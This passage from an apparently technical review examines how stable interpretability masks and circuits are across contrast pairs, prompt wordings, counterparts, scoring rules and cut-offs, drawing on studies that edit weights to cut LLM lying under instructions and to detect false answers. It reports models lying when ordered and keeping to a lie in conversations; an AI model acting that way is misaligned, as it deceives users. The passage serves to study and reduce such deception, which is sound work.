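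None of these three studies used matched pairs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, with their grammatical sentences, and so did *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*. Masks from two separate sets of 25 prompts in the latter study shared 49–58% of their informative weights, meaning those with a positive score. The last two rows of the table convert published shares into Jaccard overlaps:

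| Study | Matched pairs | Sets compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavus and colleagues | No | Bootstrap samples | 0.45–0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | No | 100 problems and the 378 that include them | 0.82 |
| Blicharz and Grunwald | No | Training sets with most texts in common | 0.67–0.76 |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Yes | Separate halves of 500 pairs | 0.46–0.90 |
| *Resisting Harmful Instructions* | Yes | Separate sets of 25 prompts | 0.32–0.41 |

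Matching reduces noise in the scores, but it evidently doesn't make a mask stable when there are only 25 pairs. The table can't show how much matching helps, because the studies also differ in their behaviours, scores and numbers of examples.

Research on circuits, the sets of connections between components that carry out a task, has reached similar conclusions with matched prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, rebuilt circuits from 100 bootstrap samples per task in GPT-2 and two small Llama models and found them highly unstable. In GPT-2 they also computed exact patching effects instead of the usual gradient estimates. The exact effects also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the gradient estimates are not the only source of the instability. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data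 and report how much the circuit changes.

A strict cut-off makes masks less stable than the scores behind them. If two sets of pairs give neurons normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9, the two masks of the top 0.1% share only about 44% of their neurons, an overlap of 0.28, because many neurons just above the cut-off in one list are just below it in the other. Real scores often have more extreme values at the top, which makes the masks more stable. Reporting the correlation between the full lists alongside the overlap shows whether the scores themselves disagree or only the ranking near the cut-off.

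### Changing the wording

More pairs with the same wording make a mask more stable, but the mask may still miss neurons that matter for other wordings. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) showed this for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2. They took 1,000 sentences from several templates, found a circuit for each sentence and compared the circuits. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

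Noise would also have reduced the overlap within the groups, so the model seems to use different connections for different templates. Circuits also depended on the template in another small model, Pythia-160M, and in two other tasks. Training models to use fewer connections did not clearly solve the problem.

Averaging over such templates can be misleading. Suppose ten neurons have a difference of 2 on one template and 0 on the other, and ten other neurons show the reverse. All twenty then have an average score of 1. A neuron with a weak difference of 1.2 on both templates outranks them all, and a mask of ten neurons leaves out at least half of those that respond strongly. It is safer to score each template separately and pool the scores only if the masks agree.

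Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because the task can be worded in endlessly many ways. Their evidence comes from two small models, which is limited support for such a general claim. Different wordings can also activate different early components that produce the same later state. That would fit Gong and colleagues' finding that one vector controlled calls on coding tasks, web searches and requests without an action verb.

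The lying experiments in *Resisting Harmful Instructions* changed the wording of the target requests but kept the counterparts, which ask for a truthful answer. One set told the model to lie, one asked for a wrong answer as part of a story, and one asked for a wrong answer as if by honest mistake. As a placebo, a fourth set asked for the truth in other words. These are the changes in the rate of lying on held-out prompts, in percentage points, after deleting the selected weights:

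| Model | Lying before | Lie | Fiction | Mistake | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | −26.7 | −51.9 | −39.6 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −24.2 | −28.8 | −27.9 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.4% | −4.5 | −11.8 | −3.1 | +4.7 |
| Falcon3-3B | 25.0% | −8.2 | −14.4 | −16.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | −4.2 | −4.3 | −4.9 | +1.8 |
| Average | | −13.5 | −22.2 | −18.3 | +0.1 |

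The explicit orders to lie worked worst on four of the five models. They should have worked best if the masks had captured an intention to deceive, so this supports the researchers' view that the pairs pick out a response to orders to state something false. The choice of wording changes the size of the effect a good deal, but Llama accounts for much of the difference. Without Llama, the averages are 10.3 points for lying, 14.8 for fiction and 13.0 for mistakes.

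The placebo mask had no effect, even though its Jaccard overlap with the explicit-lie mask was 0.835, about 40 times the chance level for masks containing 4% of the weights. This is possible because most of each mask is the near-zero filler described earlier, which is largely the same for any prompts. If informative weights make up at most a fifth of a mask, as in the main experiment, two masks could differ in all of them and still share at least 80% of their contents. Overlap should therefore be computed only on weights that passed the contrast threshold.

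A larger experiment in the same study compared seven prompt formats. The order to lie could be in the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document. Other formats asked for multiple-choice, true-or-false or paragraph-length answers, and one was a conversation in which the model had already answered once. The researchers built a mask and a steering vector from 200 pairs in each format, then tested both on all seven, using new facts and new wordings of the order. The averages cover four models:

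| Single-turn tests | Weight edit | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers in formats other than the one used to build it | 95.8% | 83.4% |
| Worst combination of formats | 87.9% | 54.8% |
| Gap between the best and worst format to build from | 2.7 points | 10.4 points |

The edit depends less than steering on the construction format, but most of the contrast in the last row comes from Llama, where the gap was 2.6 points for the edit and 29.5 for steering. On the other three models, the gaps average 2.7 points for the edit and 4.1 for steering, and steering was slightly more consistent on Phi-4-mini. The edit was applied across many layers and the steering vector at only one, so the results do not show that weights are inherently the better place to intervene. The study cites earlier work in which steering vectors transferred unevenly to new settings and depended on how consistent the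 contrast pairs were.

The results for conversations are mixed. Averaged over the seven construction formats, the edit raised Llama's share of honest answers from 21.4% to 90.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 60.7% to 86.5%. Phi-4-mini's share fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.2%, and Falcon3-3B's fell from 58.4% to 51.3%. High consistency across single-turn formats therefore didn't guarantee that the edit would work after the model had given a false answer.

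### Changing only the counterpart

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the altered prompt in activation patching "essentially defines the task". The study alters prompts in two ways. Swapping the letter of the correct option helps to find components that handle letters, while swapping its content helps to find components that handle the answer itself.

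Benchmarks do not usually test how the choice of pairs affects the result. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours, assigns each prompt a fixed counterpart so that all methods are compared on the same pairs. This makes the methods easier to rank but does not show whether the ranking would change with different counterparts. Méloux and colleagues varied the counterpart by adding random noise of different strengths to the prompt's token vectors, but noise is a poor guide to what would happen with another real request.

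Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They rank neurons on programming problems, then exclude those that also rank highly on ordinary text from Wikipedia, which serves as a loose, unmatched counterpart. To test this choice, they replaced the Wikipedia text with a broad sample of web pages and changed nothing else. Silencing the selected neurons reduced accuracy on the original programming problems from 82.3% to 3.2% with the Wikipedia text and to 3.7% with the web pages. Across six tests, the largest difference between the two versions was 3.03 points.

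This is a mild test, because both sources are general text. Programming accuracy was also close to zero in both cases, which left little room for a difference to appear. The test compares only the effects of the two masks, not the neurons in them.

More drastic changes of contrast had much larger consequences in *Resisting Harmful Instructions*. For one mask, both prompts contained the same order to lie, and the contrast was between a false and a true answer written after it. For another, both prompts were conversations in which the model had already lied, and it either kept to the lie or corrected itself. These are the rates of honest answers:

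| Mask | Llama, LIARS' BENCH | Phi-4-mini, LIARS' BENCH | Phi-4-mini, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 66.9% | 57.5% |
| Order to lie or tell the truth | 93.0% | 88.4% | 47.9% |
| False or true answer | 50.2% | 68.0% | 51.5% |
| Keeping to a lie or correcting it | 43.5% | 68.0% | 73.1% |

On Phi-4-mini, the mask built from corrections helped in conversations, where the main mask did harm, but had almost no effect on new orders to lie. Conversations on Llama and Falcon3-3B did not show the same improvement. Each of the three contrasts could be described as finding "the weights behind lying", but they identify weights with different effects. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the counterpart, because the target requests, the number of pairs and the tokens used for scoring also changed.

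For function calls, no published study appears to have changed only the counterpart and compared the resulting masks. The four counterparts to "Check the weather in Oslo" described earlier would make a good test. A researcher could build one mask with each, measure how much the masks overlap, and test every mask on held-out pairs of all four kinds. The mask built with the counterpart that calls another function should lack the neurons behind the decision to call, since both of its prompts lead to a call. Neurons found in the other three masks but not in that one would therefore be better candidates for that decision than neurons found in only one mask.

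The obvious design, which uses the same target requests four times, would inflate the overlaps. Let *X* be a neuron's activation on the target request, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ its activations on two counterparts. If all three are independent noise with variance 1, then

Cov(*X* − *Y*₁, *X* − *Y*₂) = Var(*X*) = 1

The differences each have variance 2, so their correlation is 1/2. With normally distributed scores, two masks of the top 0.1% would share roughly 5% of their neurons, about fifty times the chance level, even if no neuron responded to the behaviour. Using separate target requests for each counterpart avoids this. The researcher should then compare the resulting overlap with that of two masks built from separate pairs with the same kind of counterpart.

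### Changing the score or the cut-off

Different rules for selecting weights can produce almost entirely different masks from the same pairs. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions*, two such rules, the graded contrast and set difference, produced masks with a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.04, whether they selected 1% or 8% of the weights.

This figure is low partly because the masks differ in size. With a budget of 4%, the graded mask contains 4% of the weights but the set-difference mask only 0.7–1.1%, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 0.28 even if the larger mask had contained all of the smaller one. The share of set-difference weights that were also in the graded mask is more informative. It was 4–10%, whereas a random 4% of all weights would contain about 4% of them, which suggests that the two rules agree little more than they would by chance.

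But most of the shared weights are probably informative rather than filler, because set difference mainly selects weights with high scores, and weights close to zero rarely score high. A random set the size of the informative part would contain less than 1% of the set-difference weights. On that basis, the two rules' selections overlap several times more than expected by chance, though they still differ on most weights.

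A better estimate of each component's effect can make the selection more stable. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient between the two requests by the total change in activation. Wu and colleagues divide the path from the counterpart to the target request into small steps and multiply each gradient by the change during its own step:

score = Σ (gradient at step *k*) × (change in activation during step *k*)

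Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 4 in the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0.1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 4 × (1 + 0.1)/2 = 2.2, and 2 of that comes from the gradient in the first step, when the activation wasn't changing. The new score is 0 × 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Circuits built from separate samples of 1,000 pairs overlapped at least as much with the new score as with integrated gradients, and often more. The two scores' circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

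The choice of tokens can matter more than the choice of formula. Wang and colleagues normally score neurons at every token the model writes, which gives 98,560 observations from 378 programming problems. Silencing the neurons selected this way reduced accuracy on those problems to 3.2%. When they scored neurons only at the first token of each answer, accuracy after silencing was still 70.4%. They attribute the difference to the smaller number of observations. The first token may also reveal little about programming ability, since many answers open in the same way. For a function call, however, the decision appears at the first token.

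The cut-off can change the conclusion just as much. The table shows accuracy after Wang and colleagues silenced different shares of the MLP neurons in each layer:

| Neurons silenced | Problems used for scoring | New programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.10% | 75.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.25% | 64.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.50% | 59.3% | 40.2% |
| 0.75% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| 1.00% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

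A researcher who tested only the top 1% of neurons would conclude that programming depends on them almost completely, but testing only the top 0.1% would suggest that they hardly matter for new problems. Researchers can avoid defending a single cut-off by reporting the whole curve, with random neurons silenced at each step for comparison.

### When the mask changes but the effect does not

Edits with consistent effects don't necessarily change the same weights. In the format experiment, the informative weights from different formats overlapped by only 18–65%, although the edits worked almost equally well. Across pairs of formats, the correlation between mask overlap and transfer was between 0.02 and 0.43. Success rates were close to the maximum, which lowers such correlations because there is little variation to explain, but also shows that very different masks can all work.

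The same is true of the two scoring rules on Llama. Their masks barely overlapped, yet the graded contrast raised honest answers on LIARS' BENCH from 37.2% to 93.5%, and the better version of set difference raised them to 78.9%. Resampling the prompts changed the result even less. Three random draws of 25 prompts gave between 84.1% and 90.0% honest answers on the prompts used for tuning, compared with 32.8% for the unedited model, although masks from separate draws shared only about half of their informative weights.

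Detection can be stable in the same way. The neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected for biomedical questions did not overlap with those they selected for web questions. Yet the classifier trained on web questions recognised false answers to biomedical ones with a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Blicharz and Grunwald used classifiers to detect AI-written text. When they chose units without using any text from a given family of AI models, classifiers restricted to those units kept 86–94% of the accuracy achieved with all units.

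Showing that the neurons affect the model's own answers requires separate evidence. Silencing the neurons for general trivia lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the small drop wasn't specific to the selected neurons. If the selected neurons had caused false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy.

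Different masks can have the same effect for two main reasons. The masks may share a small core of neurons that produces most of the effect, or the model may have several sets of neurons that can each change the behaviour. To tell which, a researcher can edit only the neurons found in both masks, then only those unique to each. If the shared neurons produce the full effect and the others do nothing, the core is a better-supported mask than either original. If the neurons unique to each mask change the behaviour by themselves, the behaviour has no single location at this level of detail, much as edits in different places produced the same notation in the small Qwen model.

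The reverse can happen too. The placebo mask closely resembled the explicit-lie mask but had no effect, and the main mask reduced lying under single orders but not in conversations on two models. The table shows how to read each combination when the researcher varies the pairs:

| Mask | Effect | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The pairs reliably identify neurons that influence the behaviour, unless all the pairs share a confound | Change the counterpart and test the mask on other behaviours |
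| Stable | Unstable | The neurons reliably respond to the prompts, but their influence depends on the request, or filler makes the mask look stable | Remove the filler and test each kind of request separately |
| Unstable | Stable | The masks share a small core, or several sets of neurons can change the behaviour | Edit the shared neurons alone, then the rest |
| Unstable | Unstable | There are too few pairs, or the model handles the requests in different ways | Add pairs and score each wording separately |
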